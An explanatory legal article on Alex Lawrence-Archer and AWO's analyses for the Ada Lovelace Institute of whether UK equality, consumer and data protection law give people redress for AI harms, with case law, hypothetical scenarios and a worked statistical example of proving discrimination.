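# Alex Lawrence-Archer on UK equality and consumer law as remedies for AI harms

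## Who Alex Lawrence-Archer is and how his firm tests legal protection

Alex Lawrence-Archer is a solicitor at AWO, a London law firm and consultancy that specialises in data rights, the rights people have over information that organisations hold about them. In 2023 and again in 2025, AWO examined whether existing UK law protects people from AI harms, meaning loss, unfair treatment or injury from the use of an AI system. It found large gaps in that protection both times. AWO did this work for the Ada Lovelace Institute (Ada), a research institute that the Nuffield Foundation set up in 2018 to study how data and AI can serve the public.

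The UK has no general statute on AI. Someone rejected by a recruitment tool, or misled about money by a chatbot, has to seek help under laws that Parliament mostly wrote for other purposes. To get redress, such as compensation, a corrected decision or a refund, that person needs a law that covers the harm, evidence that the harm happened, and an affordable way to enforce their rights.

### Career and works

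Before joining AWO, Lawrence-Archer was a litigator at the City firm Linklaters, according to *Alex Lawrence-Archer*, his profile on the Social Market Foundation think tank's website. He also spent four years in international development, working on counter-extremism projects in Kenya, Brussels and New York while doing unpaid legal work for claimants in East African land cases. He became chief operating officer of Brolly, an insurance start-up, in the year before the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect. He then moved to the same post at the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government body, where he set up a team to study public attitudes to AI.

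At AWO he advises and litigates. His profile in Chambers, a directory that ranks lawyers, lists his particular fields as facial recognition, the regulation of AI harms, generative AI and privacy, NHS data, online platforms and the data rights of gig workers. The list doesn't include equality law or consumer law, which he approaches as a data protection and public law specialist looking for other remedies an injured person might use. His best-known client is probably Tanya O'Carroll. According to speaker notes from CPDP, a data protection conference, he acted for her in a case against Meta over the right to object to online direct marketing. The parties settled out of court in early 2025. He also advises organisations on the other side of such disputes, including trade unions that have to answer complicated requests for personal data.

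On 10 May 2023, Lawrence-Archer gave evidence to a House of Commons committee about proposed changes to data protection law. The witness list in Hansard's *Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill* (2023) describes him as a solicitor for AWO, "a data rights agency".

Two months later the Ada Lovelace Institute published a summary of the first of the two analyses in *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023). The institute credits the legal work to AWO and names no individual author. Lawrence-Archer was the firm's spokesman on the work and called it "our legal analysis", but the findings are the firm's rather than his own.

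Lawrence-Archer and his colleague Lucie Audibert carried out the legal analysis behind Ada's 2025 report *The Regulation of Delegation*, according to AWO's LinkedIn page. The analysis covered what Ada calls Advanced AI Assistants, which are conversational, personalised systems that take on roles such as adviser, agent or companion. Summaries of the result differ in strength. MLex's *UK law inadequate for protection against advanced AI assistants, study finds* (2025) uses the phrase "no meaningful protection", while *Advanced AI Assistants*, a note by the law firm Wiggin, quotes a conclusion that the law of England and Wales offers "insufficient protection". The milder wording is closer to the account in *UK Laws Do Not Provide Effective Protection From Chatbot Harms* (Smakman, 2025), where Julia Smakman, one of the two people at Ada who commissioned the analysis, describes patchy coverage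 and laws that fit awkwardly.

He has also written a practice note for lawyers on transparency in public sector AI. He and Ravi Naik, the head of AWO, wrote an October 2023 analysis for the campaign group Connected by Data.

### Why the question arose

On 29 March 2023 Rishi Sunak's government presented Parliament with a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023). Inside Privacy's *UK Government Adopts a Pro-Innovation Approach to AI Regulation* reported that ministers planned neither new AI legislation nor a new regulator. The European Union was drafting a comprehensive AI Act at the time. Ministers proposed instead that existing regulators, each in its own field, apply five principles: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and "contestability and redress". Regulators would have no statutory duty to follow these principles, at least at first.

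Two of the principles rely heavily on existing law. Computing's *UK aims for 'agile' AI regulation* summarises fairness as using AI in ways that comply with statutes such as the Equality Act, without discrimination or unfair commercial outcomes. Contestability and redress meant that people should have clear routes for disputing a harmful decision. But a principle doesn't create a route by itself. If the Equality Act gives a rejected job applicant no claim she can use, telling a regulator to promote fairness under the Act does little for her. Ministers seem to have been aware of this difficulty, because they asked in their consultation whether the current routes to redress for AI harms were adequate. AWO's 2023 analysis in effect answers that question at length.

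The answer matters most in areas without a specialist regulator. Ada pointed to recruitment and employment, policing, education, retail, and central government work such as paying benefits. Nobody has clear overall charge of how organisations in these areas use AI. According to AWO, the only rules there that apply to an AI system before it causes harm come from economy-wide laws, chiefly the UK GDPR and the Equality Act. Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Artificial Intelligence* raises the same worry about the equality regulator. It argues that it makes little sense for the regulator to issue non-binding guidance and wait for problems to appear when the Equality Act already has visible gaps.

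The approach has largely stayed the same despite changes of government since then. In December 2025 Smakman wrote that ministers had still not announced a timetable for an AI bill, which she took as a sign that they believe existing regulation already covers AI. According to Stephenson Harwood's *AI regulation in the UK*, the UK does not ban any use of AI outright, but developers and users can still break laws on data protection, employment and discrimination.

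### The laws in question

The Equality Act 2010, the main anti-discrimination statute in Great Britain, forbids employers, service providers and public bodies from treating people worse because of any of nine protected characteristics: age, disability, gender reassignment, marriage and civil partnership, pregnancy and maternity, race, religion or belief, sex, and sexual orientation. It also forbids indirect discrimination, in which an organisation applies the same rule to everyone, the rule puts people who share a characteristic at a particular disadvantage, and the organisation cannot justify it. The regulator is the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC).

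Consumer law sets out what traders owe consumers, chiefly through two Acts. The Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires traders to perform services with reasonable care and skill. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 prohibits unfair commercial practices, such as misleading people into a purchase. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces consumer law, and in March 2026 it published guidance on how that law applies to AI agents. SCL's *When AI Acts* gives "Consumer Law Applies, Full Stop" as the guidance's central message.

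The UK GDPR governs what organisations may do with information about identifiable people. It gives people the right to ask an organisation for a copy of the data it holds about them, which is called a subject access request. In 2023, its Article 22 also barred organisations, with some exceptions, from leaving decisions with serious effects on a person entirely to a machine. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) was responsible for enforcing that rule.

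### Three scenarios

At Ada's request, AWO tested these protections on three invented uses of AI that could do unintended harm, looking in each case for what would protect the people affected or help them afterwards.

The first case is a workplace in which an AI system manages the shifts. The possible harms include discrimination and generally worse working conditions, which can make a job miserable without singling out any group. In the second case, a lender uses AI to analyse biometric data (measurements of the body, such as a face, a tone of voice or a way of walking) as part of a mortgage application. An applicant would find it very hard to see how the system had used these to judge her as a borrower. In the third case, a chatbot at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), the ministry that pays most state benefits, advises people who are applying for benefits. It runs on a foundation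 model, a large general-purpose model of the kind that underlies ChatGPT. A claimant who follows wrong advice may lose money she was entitled to.

The comparison is useful because the settings are overseen differently. Mortgage lending has a powerful specialist regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), and a free ombudsman, which settles complaints without a court. Employment has tribunals but no regulator that oversees the whole field. The DWP is a central government department, and Ada counts benefits administration among the activities that no regulator directly supervises. Any difference in protection between the cases may therefore come from the institutions around the AI system as much as from the system itself.

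Ada's summary of the 2023 results does not mention consumer law. The choice of cases partly explains this. The worker and the benefits claimant are not customers of the organisation that uses the AI, and the FCA's own rules provide much of the mortgage applicant's protection. In the four 2025 scenarios, people directly use a product, an assistant for wellbeing, money, legal advice or companionship, so consumer law becomes relevant.

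Ada also asked AWO to assume that the white paper's proposals would take effect and that Parliament would pass the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill as it then stood. Ada expected the bill to lift the ban on many kinds of automated decision and require safeguards instead, such as a way to contest the outcome. The government's successors never revived the bill, but Parliament made a similar change to the rules on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The 2023 findings on data protection therefore describe a bill that never became law, though the current law on automated decisions resembles it. The findings on the Equality Act depend much less on Ada's assumptions.

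### Five questions

AWO put the same five questions to each scenario:

1. Does the law require the decision-maker to consider anything before using the system?
2. Is a regulator likely to prevent the harm by enforcing those requirements?
3. Could the person affected find out about the harm and produce evidence of it?
4. Does she have a legal right to redress?
5. Is it practical for her to enforce that right?

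The answers are short ratings, such as "low", "medium" or "impractical", with a few lines of reasons. They are lawyers' judgements about three hypothetical scenarios. No court has ruled on these scenarios, and Ada's summary doesn't count real claims. The method is good at showing that a route to redress is missing or blocked, but less reliable for judging how often people succeed where a route exists.

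The questions start with preventing harm and then turn to remedying it. Rules and regulators may prevent harm, but both are needed, because compliance with a duty that no one enforces depends on the organisation's goodwill. If prevention fails, the injured person must discover the harm, be able to prove it, and have a legal claim worth bringing.

Suppose that the shift system gives fewer hours to workers who cannot start before nine, and that most of them are mothers of young children. On paper, this could well be indirect sex discrimination. But a woman who sees only her own rota won't know about the pattern, so she won't bring a claim, however strong the Equality Act is on this point. If a colleague compares rotas and shows her the pattern, she still needs a tribunal that will hear her case in reasonable time and for less than she stands to win. If the system instead gives everyone equally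 bad hours, she has no discrimination claim, even if she has excellent evidence and easy access to a tribunal.

So a good answer to one question cannot make up for a bad answer to another, and averaging the ratings would be a mistake. If half of the injured people who reached each of the last three hurdles got past it, only one in eight would get redress. In the mortgage case, for example, AWO rated the right to redress as good and its enforcement as practical, but the chance of discovering the harm as poor.

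Lawrence-Archer gave a shorter version of the test when Ada's report came out, in a statement carried by Computer Weekly's *‘Significant gaps’ in UK AI regulation, says Ada Lovelace Institute*. He named four conditions for protecting ordinary people from online harms: regulation, strong regulators, rights to redress, and "realistic avenues for those rights to be ...". These match four of AWO's five questions almost exactly. The remaining question, whether a person can find out about the harm and prove it, has no clear counterpart, though "realistic" could be read to require that people know they have been wronged.

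## Which AI harms equality law and consumer law cover

The Equality Act covers AI harms linked to a protected characteristic, and consumer law covers those that businesses cause to their customers. Many of the harms in AWO's scenarios fit neither description, or fit one only in part.

### The reach of the Equality Act

The Equality Act covers unfair treatment only if it is connected with one of the nine protected characteristics and happened in a setting that the Act regulates. The main settings are work, education, housing, services to the public, and public functions such as policing and tax collection. The Act defines these settings broadly. Work includes recruitment, so a rejected applicant can bring a claim, and it also covers many people who are not employees but contract to do work personally. A service counts whether or not the customer pays, so free apps and chatbots are included.

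AI harms therefore tend to fall outside the Act because it does not protect the relevant characteristic, rather than because of the setting. Krupiy (2024), in *The Need to Update the Equality Act 2010*, notes that the list of protected characteristics leaves out socio-economic background and is closed, which means a judge cannot add to it.

In AWO's shift-management case, for example, the firm found that the Equality Act and the UK GDPR would support claims for some of the harms, but not for a decline in working conditions that affects everyone alike. The Employment Rights Act 1996 adds some protection for dismissed employees, but does little for those who still have the job and want a manageable rota. The Employment Rights Act 2025 would address part of this problem by giving some workers on irregular hours a right to reasonable notice of shifts. Ministers planned to bring that right into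 force in 2027.

### The 2023 ratings

Two of AWO's five questions concern the content of the law, and the Ada Lovelace Institute published these ratings for them:

| Scenario | Legal requirements before use | Legal right to redress |
|---|---|---|
| AI shift management | Limited | Medium |
| Biometric mortgage assessment | Medium | Good |
| DWP benefits chatbot | Low | Medium |

The mortgage applicant has the best protection because the FCA's rules apply as well as equality law, which also covers the shift worker. AWO suggested that those rules, together with the UK GDPR and the Equality Act, might prevent a lender from using the biometric tool in the way described. The FCA's rules also give the applicant another ground for redress. AWO found no law that would fundamentally prevent an employer from using the shift system.

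AWO thought the UK GDPR probably did not rule out the DWP chatbot. The government's additional guidance on AI does not bind public bodies, and nobody monitors whether they follow it. A claimant who loses money can appeal against the benefit decision or ask for compensation under the department's voluntary scheme for maladministration, but the scheme may not cover all the further losses that result, such as overdraft charges.

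In all three cases, AWO rates the right to redress higher than the requirements that apply beforehand. On its account, existing law is better at giving people a claim after an AI system has harmed them than at making organisations think about the harm in advance.

### The public sector equality duty and the *Bridges* case

Section 149 of the Equality Act, the public sector equality duty, requires public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between groups. The duty applies while a body is making its decision, before anyone has suffered discrimination. Ada's summary of the DWP ratings does not mention it.

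The Court of Appeal applied the equality duty to AI in *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020). The force had been testing live facial recognition, in which cameras scan the faces of passers-by and software compares them with a watchlist. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, challenged its use after being present at two deployments. He won on three grounds. The court found that officers had too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras, and that the force's data protection assessment was deficient. It also found a breach of the equality duty, because the force had never tried to satisfy itself, directly or through independent checks, that the software was free of unacceptable bias by race or sex. The manufacturer had refused to reveal its training data, citing commercial confidentiality. The judges thought this understandable, but held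 that the police still had to meet the duty themselves because they could not delegate it.

The police force breached the duty because it had not checked whether the software was biased. The judges did not find that it was. The duty is therefore useful against public bodies that buy AI systems without checking them. The EHRC has since published guidance on the duty and begun monitoring public bodies' use of AI, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Watchdog to monitor how public bodies use AI*. But a body that investigates a system properly and has due regard to what it learns may still use it. A breach also does not entitle anyone to damages. Bridges obtained a declaration that the police had acted unlawfully.

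The duty would require DWP officials to ask whether the chatbot serves some groups worse than others. They would have good reason to ask, because a 2024 study by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues, which Krupiy cites, found that language models attributed lower intelligence to people who wrote in an African American dialect. AWO's "low" rating may therefore be a little harsh where the danger is discrimination, but it looks right for a chatbot that misinforms every claimant alike.

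### Krupiy's case for updating the Act

Krupiy, a law lecturer at Newcastle University, argues that the Equality Act has gaps even for complaints of discrimination. Besides indirect discrimination, the Act forbids direct discrimination, in which an organisation treats someone less favourably "because of" a protected characteristic. Krupiy objects that both definitions assume a straightforward link between the characteristic, the group and the bad treatment. An AI system may combine thousands of data points and assess a person by her statistical resemblance to others, so that no single characteristic accounts for the result.

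Some people disadvantaged by AI belong to groups that the Act does not recognise. Krupiy gives the example of a native Spanish speaker who was predicted to fail her International Baccalaureate Spanish exam by an algorithm, probably because it used other pupils' past grades from her school. Most pupils there came from low-income families and ethnic minorities. To the extent that her disadvantage was due to class, the Act gave her no claim.

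In other cases a recognised characteristic is involved alongside other factors. Lenddo, a credit-scoring system, gave higher scores to people who avoided one-word subject lines in their messages, on the theory that such people were careful about details. Krupiy expects such a criterion to penalise people short of time, including single parents, carers, some disabled people and those who work long hours. A woman with four children might fail where a woman with one child passes, which makes it hard to attribute the result to sex.

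The argument is convincing for direct discrimination. In *Lee v Ashers Baking Company* (2018) the Supreme Court accepted that treating people differently because of a proxy can count as direct discrimination, but only if the proxy is "indissociable" from the protected characteristic, which a weak signal about email habits will hardly ever be.

The argument is less convincing for indirect discrimination. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), the Supreme Court held that claimants need not explain why a rule disadvantages their group, and that the rule need not disadvantage every member. If women generally scored worse because of their subject lines, the success of some women would not defeat the claim. Since January 2024, section 19A of the Act has also allowed a person outside the group to claim if the rule puts him at substantively the same disadvantage, which could help a single father in Lenddo's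 pool. *Essop* also weakens another of Krupiy's examples, a system that penalises people for their shoe size. Men's and women's sizes overlap, as she says, but a penalty on small shoes would still fall mainly on women.

The problem of unlisted groups remains. Krupiy proposes a broader idea of protected characteristics and several legal tests, including one that examines how developers built the system and one that examines its effect on the applicant. But prediction always sorts people into groups, and a lender has to turn some applicants down, so Parliament would have to decide which of the groups an algorithm creates deserve protection and which are just bad credit risks.

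Organisations also have a defence to indirect discrimination if their rule is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. In a post for the Oxford Human Rights Hub, Krupiy warned that companies might use this defence to excuse poor data, by arguing that they could not afford to collect enough examples of people with different disabilities, or to have a human screen applications instead. In *Heskett v Secretary of State for Justice* (2020), the Court of Appeal confirmed that saving money is not a legitimate aim on its own, but accepted that an organisation's need to live within its means can be one. The distinction is fine, so Krupiy's concern still applies.

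### Who can use consumer law

Consumer law covers dealings between a trader and a consumer, whether or not a protected characteristic is involved. A trader is someone acting for purposes connected with a business, and a consumer is an individual acting wholly or mainly outside any business of her own. The person managed by a shift system is not her employer's consumer, because she is selling it her labour, and the Consumer Rights Act excludes contracts of employment from its rules on services. A self-employed courier who pays for a delivery app is not a consumer either, because she uses it for her business. The benefits claimant has no contract with the DWP, which pays her because a statute requires it to.

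For those who do qualify, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 sets two kinds of standard. Digital content, such as software, must be of satisfactory quality, fit for its purpose and as described, while traders need only provide services with reasonable care and skill. A buyer of digital content therefore only has to show that the product fell short, however careful its maker was, while a buyer of a service has to show that the trader was careless. This difference matters for AI because it is unsettled whether a chatbot that runs on its provider's servers counts as digital content or a service.

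Consumers get much less protection when a product is free. The quality standards for digital content apply only when the consumer pays for the content or gets it free with something she has paid for. They don't cover an assistant that anyone can use for nothing, although a trader may still be liable if free content damages the user's device or other digital content. The rules on services don't require the consumer to pay a price, but they do require a contract, and English law recognises a contract only if each side gives something in exchange. Whether a user's personal data would be enough is open to argument.

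The 2024 Act's ban on unfair commercial practices applies whether or not the consumer pays. According to *AI shopping agents*, a note by the law firm CMS, the definition of a commercial practice is wide enough to cover how companies design and operate AI agents. Traders break the rules if they mislead consumers, leave out important information, use aggressive pressure or fall short of professional diligence. Unless the practice is on a list of those that are always unfair, it must also be likely to make the average consumer take a "transactional decision" that she would not otherwise have taken, meaning a decision about buying, paying for or keeping a product, or about using contractual rights over it. Although the decision must be about a product, courts have read the phrase broadly. In *Trento Sviluppo* (2013), the EU's Court of Justice, interpreting the directive behind the earlier UK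 rules, held that it covers the decision to enter a shop.

### The four assistants

The four assistants in the 2025 analysis are consumer products, at least on the surface. Smakman nevertheless reports significant gaps in every case.

The wellbeing assistant seems attuned to its user's feelings but fails to detect that her mental health is getting worse, and does not direct her to professional help. Strict safety rules would apply if it were a medical device, but under UK law it is one only if the manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose. A product sold as "emotional support" probably does not qualify. Mills & Reeve, a law firm writing about AI tools that take notes in clinics, also describes intended purpose as central. Smakman calls this kind of protection all or nothing. The wording of an advertisement could decide which of two products has to meet medical standards, even if they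 hold almost identical conversations with a depressed user.

Her injuries are also hard to classify. Negligence law compensates people for recognised psychiatric illness, but not for loneliness, withdrawal from friends or emotional dependence on an app. Contract law may be slightly more generous. Judges rarely award damages for distress caused by a breach of contract, but in *Farley v Skinner* (2001) the House of Lords confirmed that they can when an important object of the contract was pleasure or peace of mind. A contract for a paid wellbeing app could fit that exception if the user can show which promise the provider broke.

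The second assistant manages purchases and investments, and makes choices that are not in the user's best financial interests. Consumer law has the most to offer in this case. If the provider hides that it earns commission from certain sellers, the user may well have been misled into buying from them. But the 2024 Act is about decisions that consumers take, and if the assistant buys without asking, the user has taken no decision about that purchase. A court might look instead at the user's decision to sign up or to leave the assistant switched on. Smakman lists the legal status of assistants' "decisions" among the issues that existing legal frameworks were not designed to handle.

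In the third scenario, a legal centre offers an assistant that helps people on legal aid draft responses in housing and benefits cases. It gives wrong advice, and a user loses income. If the developer's only contract is with the centre, she cannot use the Consumer Rights Act against the developer and would probably have to sue it for negligence. She would then have to prove that the developer fell below the required standard of care, which Smakman says nobody has clearly defined for products this new. Failing to stop an assistant from inventing law might not count as a breach. A plain error about settled law would probably be negligent if judges compared the assistant with a competent housing adviser, but a known error rate with an on-screen warning might be acceptable if they compared its maker with other careful software developers. Smakman adds that courts may expect users to have taken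 opportunities to limit their losses, so trusting the assistant too much could weaken the claim.

This user may be worse off than the claimant in AWO's 2023 case who got equally bad advice from the DWP's own chatbot. Both can appeal against a benefit decision, but the DWP's compensation scheme covers only mistakes made by the DWP.

The fourth assistant is a companion that gradually reinforces one ideology until its user holds more intolerant political views. Neither area of law does much to address this. Consumer law is of little help because a change of political opinion is not a decision about a product. The provider might break the 2024 Act if it used flattery or pressure to keep the user subscribed, but the remedy would concern the subscription, not his opinions. The Equality Act protects people from being treated worse because of their beliefs, but not from having those beliefs influenced.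 According to Smakman, the law provides no clear recourse for emotional harm or influence on opinion.

### Whether existing law is enough

Successive governments have held that existing regulation already covers AI, and there are respectable arguments for this view. Equality and consumer law apply to conduct whatever technology a business uses, so they don't go out of date with each new model. Some regulators agree. According to Computer Weekly, they told MPs and Lords that the Equality Act largely provided the legal framework for dealing with AI discrimination, and that they lacked resources more than statutory powers.

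Private law can also develop case by case. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation after its website chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares. The decision does not bind English courts, but it rests on principles that they share. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers, published a statement in 2019 that cryptoassets could be property, and the High Court adopted its reasoning within weeks. Young reports in *When chatbots mislead* that the taskforce began consulting in January 2026 on a similar statement about liability for AI harms. She is more cautious about misrepresentation, because its traditional principles depend on human intention and agency.

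Critics reply that laws that cover AI only by accident leave too much out. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights in October 2025 that the UK regulates AI "only incidentally and not well", Computer Weekly reported. The committee largely agreed. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), it accepted that many laws may already apply but called the overall position "patchy and confused". It also objected that large developers can pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to prevent harm. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed inadequate liability and redress among ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety.

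The critics' argument is stronger for most of the harms described here. The regulators' evidence was about discrimination and other breaches of rights, and more money for the EHRC would not give a worker a legal claim over a rota that is equally bad for everyone. Given enough cases, judges can work out a standard of care for chatbots, but only legislation can add a tenth protected characteristic to the Equality Act or extend the quality standards for digital content to free products.

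The government still has no timetable for an AI bill. On 20 November 2026 it replied to the human rights committee by stressing the role of existing specialist regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Ten days later the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that agreement on common international principles should come before further national legislation. He hopes to secure that agreement at the G20 summit in November 2027. His AI minister had promised in October to "legislate wherever necessary" (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*), and that month ministers did propose adding a clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The clause would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to Smith's *Britain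 is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026). These powers might prevent some harms, but they would not give an injured person a new claim.

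## Finding out about and proving discrimination by an algorithm

A worker whose case falls within the Equality Act still has to prove it. Most of the facts she needs are in her employer's records or in software the employer bought from another company, and she has few ways to access either before she starts a claim.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

A claimant alleging direct discrimination has to show that an organisation treated her less favourably than it treated, or would have treated, someone else in materially the same circumstances, and that the reason was a protected characteristic. She doesn't have to show hostility. The organisation can defend direct discrimination as justified only in cases about age, so the reason for the treatment matters a great deal.

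It is hard to see from outside why an algorithm produced a particular result. A shift tool discriminates directly if it marks workers down for being women, or if it uses a criterion that corresponds exactly to sex. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), the council let people swim free once they reached state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. The House of Lords held that this was direct discrimination against a man of 61. Someone with access to the shift tool could look for direct discrimination by changing only the sex on a worker's record and seeing whether her shifts changed, but the worker can't do this because she sees only her rota.

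For indirect discrimination, section 19 of the Act requires the claimant to prove that the organisation applies a rule (a "provision, criterion or practice") to everyone, that the rule puts her group at a particular disadvantage, and that it puts her at that disadvantage too. The organisation then has to prove any justification.

An indirect discrimination claim suits algorithms better than a direct one because it concerns results. As Lady Hale explained in the UK Supreme Court's *Essop and others v Home Office (UK Border Agency)* (2017), a direct claim requires a protected characteristic to cause the treatment, whereas an indirect claim requires the rule to cause the disadvantage. The claimant in an indirect claim need not show that sex or race played any part in the organisation's thinking or the software's calculations.

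### How much the claimant has to prove first

People who discriminate seldom admit it, so section 136 of the Act eases the burden of proof on claimants. The claimant must first establish facts from which a tribunal could decide, without any other explanation, that the organisation discriminated. The tribunal must then find that it did, unless the organisation proves otherwise.

The UK Supreme Court's decision in *Royal Mail Group Ltd v Efobi* (2021) showed how demanding this is. Mr Efobi, a postman born in Nigeria with qualifications in computing, applied unsuccessfully for more than 30 managerial and technical jobs at Royal Mail. The court rejected his argument that the wording of section 136 had relieved claimants of any initial burden. At this stage, a tribunal should look at all the evidence, whoever produces it, but ignore the employer's explanation. The claimant must still show that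 the facts he relies on are more likely than not to be true.

Royal Mail's witnesses were two managers who could describe in general terms how recruitment worked. It called none of the people who had turned Mr Efobi down. Mr Efobi argued that the tribunal should have inferred from this that the recruiters knew his race and that the successful candidates were of a different race. The court held that tribunals may draw such inferences if common sense supports them, but that this tribunal had made no legal error by declining to. It added that these two facts, even if inferred, would not have been enough to shift the burden of proof.

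An employer that recruits with AI could easily present its case in the same way, by calling a personnel manager who knows little about the software beyond its purpose. The employer itself may know no more. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Regulating AI at Work* (2026) warns that reliance on AI distances managers from decisions until they can no longer fully control or even understand them. Under *Efobi*, a rejected applicant who can show only that she is a woman, that she was qualified and that a program turned her down will probably lose. If she can show enough to shift the burden of proof, the employer must prove a non-discriminatory reason for rejecting her, and its ignorance may leave it unable to do so.

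### What *Essop* spares the claimant

Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Essop*, claimants do not have to explain why a rule disadvantages their group, a requirement that might have defeated claims about opaque software. The Home Office required staff to pass a general skills test to seek promotion to certain grades. Black and minority ethnic candidates passed at 40.3% of the rate of white candidates, and candidates aged 35 or over at 37.4% of the rate of younger ones. The likelihood of either result occurring by chance was 0.1%. Nobody knew why the pass rates differed. The Court of Appeal had accepted the Home Office's argument that the 49 claimants had to explain the difference.

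The Supreme Court held that they did not. If the same reasoning applies to software, a claimant could treat the requirement to go through the tool as the rule and rely on the tool's results without explaining how it reached them. The principle remains good law, though tribunals can still misapply it. In *Mrs A Perkins v Marston Holdings Ltd* (2025), an equal pay case, the Employment Appeal Tribunal found that the tribunal below should not have enquired into the reason for a disadvantage.

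Under the full judgment in *Essop & Ors v UK Border Agency*, published by Employment Cases Update, an employer can still defend a claim by showing that the particular claimant failed for an unrelated reason, such as not preparing or turning up late. The court also accepted statistics as an ordinary way to prove group disadvantage, but warned that a correlation is not the same as a causal link.

The *Essop* claimants had their statistics because the Home Office had commissioned a report on the test from a firm of occupational psychologists. Without that report, each would have known only that they had failed. The judgment doesn't help a claimant who cannot obtain such statistics.

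### A shift tool in numbers

Suppose that an employer uses a tool to allocate shifts among 200 men and 200 women. It gives good shifts to 60% of the men and 45% of the women, or 120 men and 90 women. One way to judge this gap of 15 percentage points is to compare it with the standard error, which is roughly the size of gap that chance would typically produce if the tool took no account of sex or anything connected with it. Overall, 52.5% of the workers get good shifts, so the standard error is

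√(0.525 × 0.475 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 0.05, or 5 percentage points.

The gap is therefore about three standard errors. A gap at least that large, in either direction, would arise by chance about three times in a thousand.

A woman who suspects that the tool discriminates probably won't have these records. Suppose she asks 20 men and 20 women about their shifts and finds the same percentages, with good shifts for 12 of the men and 9 of the women. The standard error for groups this small is nearly 16 points, so the 15-point gap is only about 0.95 standard errors.

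| Workers compared | With good shifts | Gap | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 men, 20 women | 12 and 9 | 15 points | 0.95 |
| 100 men, 100 women | 60 and 45 | 15 points | 2.1 |
| 200 men, 200 women | 120 and 90 | 15 points | 3.0 |

Chance would produce a gap like hers more than a third of the time. The tool is just as unequal as before, but she can't show it. Her employer could run the full comparison in minutes. A union that collected rotas from 100 men and 100 women would have much better evidence, although the employer could object that workers with bad shifts were keener to take part.

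Tribunals apply no fixed statistical threshold, so the small size of her survey would not necessarily defeat her claim. They consider the size of the groups, the numbers behind the percentages and whatever else they know. In *London Underground v Edwards (No 2)* (1998), a single mother was the only train driver who could not work a new roster. All of the more than 2,000 men could work it, as could the other 20 women. The Court of Appeal still upheld her claim, partly because the tribunal could rely on the common knowledge that most single parents with care of children are women. In *Dobson v North Cumbria Integrated Care NHS Foundation Trust* (2021), the Employment Appeal Tribunal also held that tribunals must take into account that women bear more of the burden of childcare.

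Knowing which criterion the tool applies therefore helps the worker a great deal. If she learns that it favours people who can start before nine, she can rely on what tribunals already accept about childcare and may need few statistics. Otherwise, her claim depends entirely on statistics.

In *Danfoss* (1989), the European Court of Justice considered a pay system so opaque that workers could not tell how their employer set their wages. It held that once a woman showed that women's average pay was lower than men's across a relatively large number of employees, the employer had to prove the system was not discriminatory. A claimant could argue for the same approach to an opaque shift tool, but she would still need figures for a large group.

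Once a claim is under way, a tribunal can order the employer to disclose its records. Before then, claimants could once question the employer through a statutory procedure, and a tribunal could draw inferences if the employer answered evasively or not at all. Parliament abolished this procedure in April 2014. A worker can still write to her employer, and a tribunal may still take silence into account, but after *Efobi* she can't count on the tribunal doing so.

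### AWO's ratings for discovery and evidence

AWO's 2023 ratings for discovering and proving the harm, published by the Ada Lovelace Institute, were "low/medium" for the shift worker and "poor" for both the mortgage applicant and the benefits claimant.

The shift worker is slightly better placed to detect discrimination because employment law entitles her to statements of pay. A payslip may help show how much work she got, but not why she got that amount or how her colleagues fared. The mortgage applicant would find the harm especially hard to identify, even if she used her rights under the UK GDPR, because the algorithm's logic is so opaque. The benefits claimant depends on the same rights and on guidance that the DWP is free to ignore.

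AWO complains, in effect, that people lack meaningful transparency in context. The law does not require an organisation to explain an automated decision when a person encounters it, and that person may not know there is anything to ask about. Public Law Project's *AI white paper consultation response* (2023) made this point about government, arguing that people cannot consider contesting a decision on the basis that AI was involved if they do not know that it was.

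Central government has since become somewhat more open. In 2024 ministers required departments to publish records of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions or deal directly with the public. The requirement is policy rather than statute. Each record describes a tool only in general terms, so the claimant could learn from it that the DWP's chatbot exists, but not why the chatbot gave her the wrong answer.

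### What data protection rights reveal

A subject access request gets a person only her own data, which doesn't show how the organisation treated anyone else. If an organisation has made a significant decision about her entirely by machine, the UK GDPR also entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". That right may not apply if, for example, a manager genuinely reviews a rota suggested by a tool before approving it.

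Where it does apply, organisations have generally been able to satisfy it by describing how a system works and what kinds of data it uses. A mortgage applicant might learn that the lender analyses her voice, but not what the lender inferred from it or how much that affected the decision. Smakman reports the same problem with Advanced AI Assistants. Users can get general information about how their data is processed, but not about how an assistant operated in a specific case. She adds that because people come to trust these products, they may not notice that anything is wrong. Unlike the shift worker, a user will often have a record of the conversation, but it won't show whether the assistant gives other people better advice.

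The right may be wider than this. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice considered the equivalent provision of the EU regulation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, where a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to produce the result. UK courts may take account of the ruling but don't have to follow it. The Ada Lovelace Institute had already proposed a clearer solution in 2023, a right to information about the logic of the specific decision, whether fully or partly automated.

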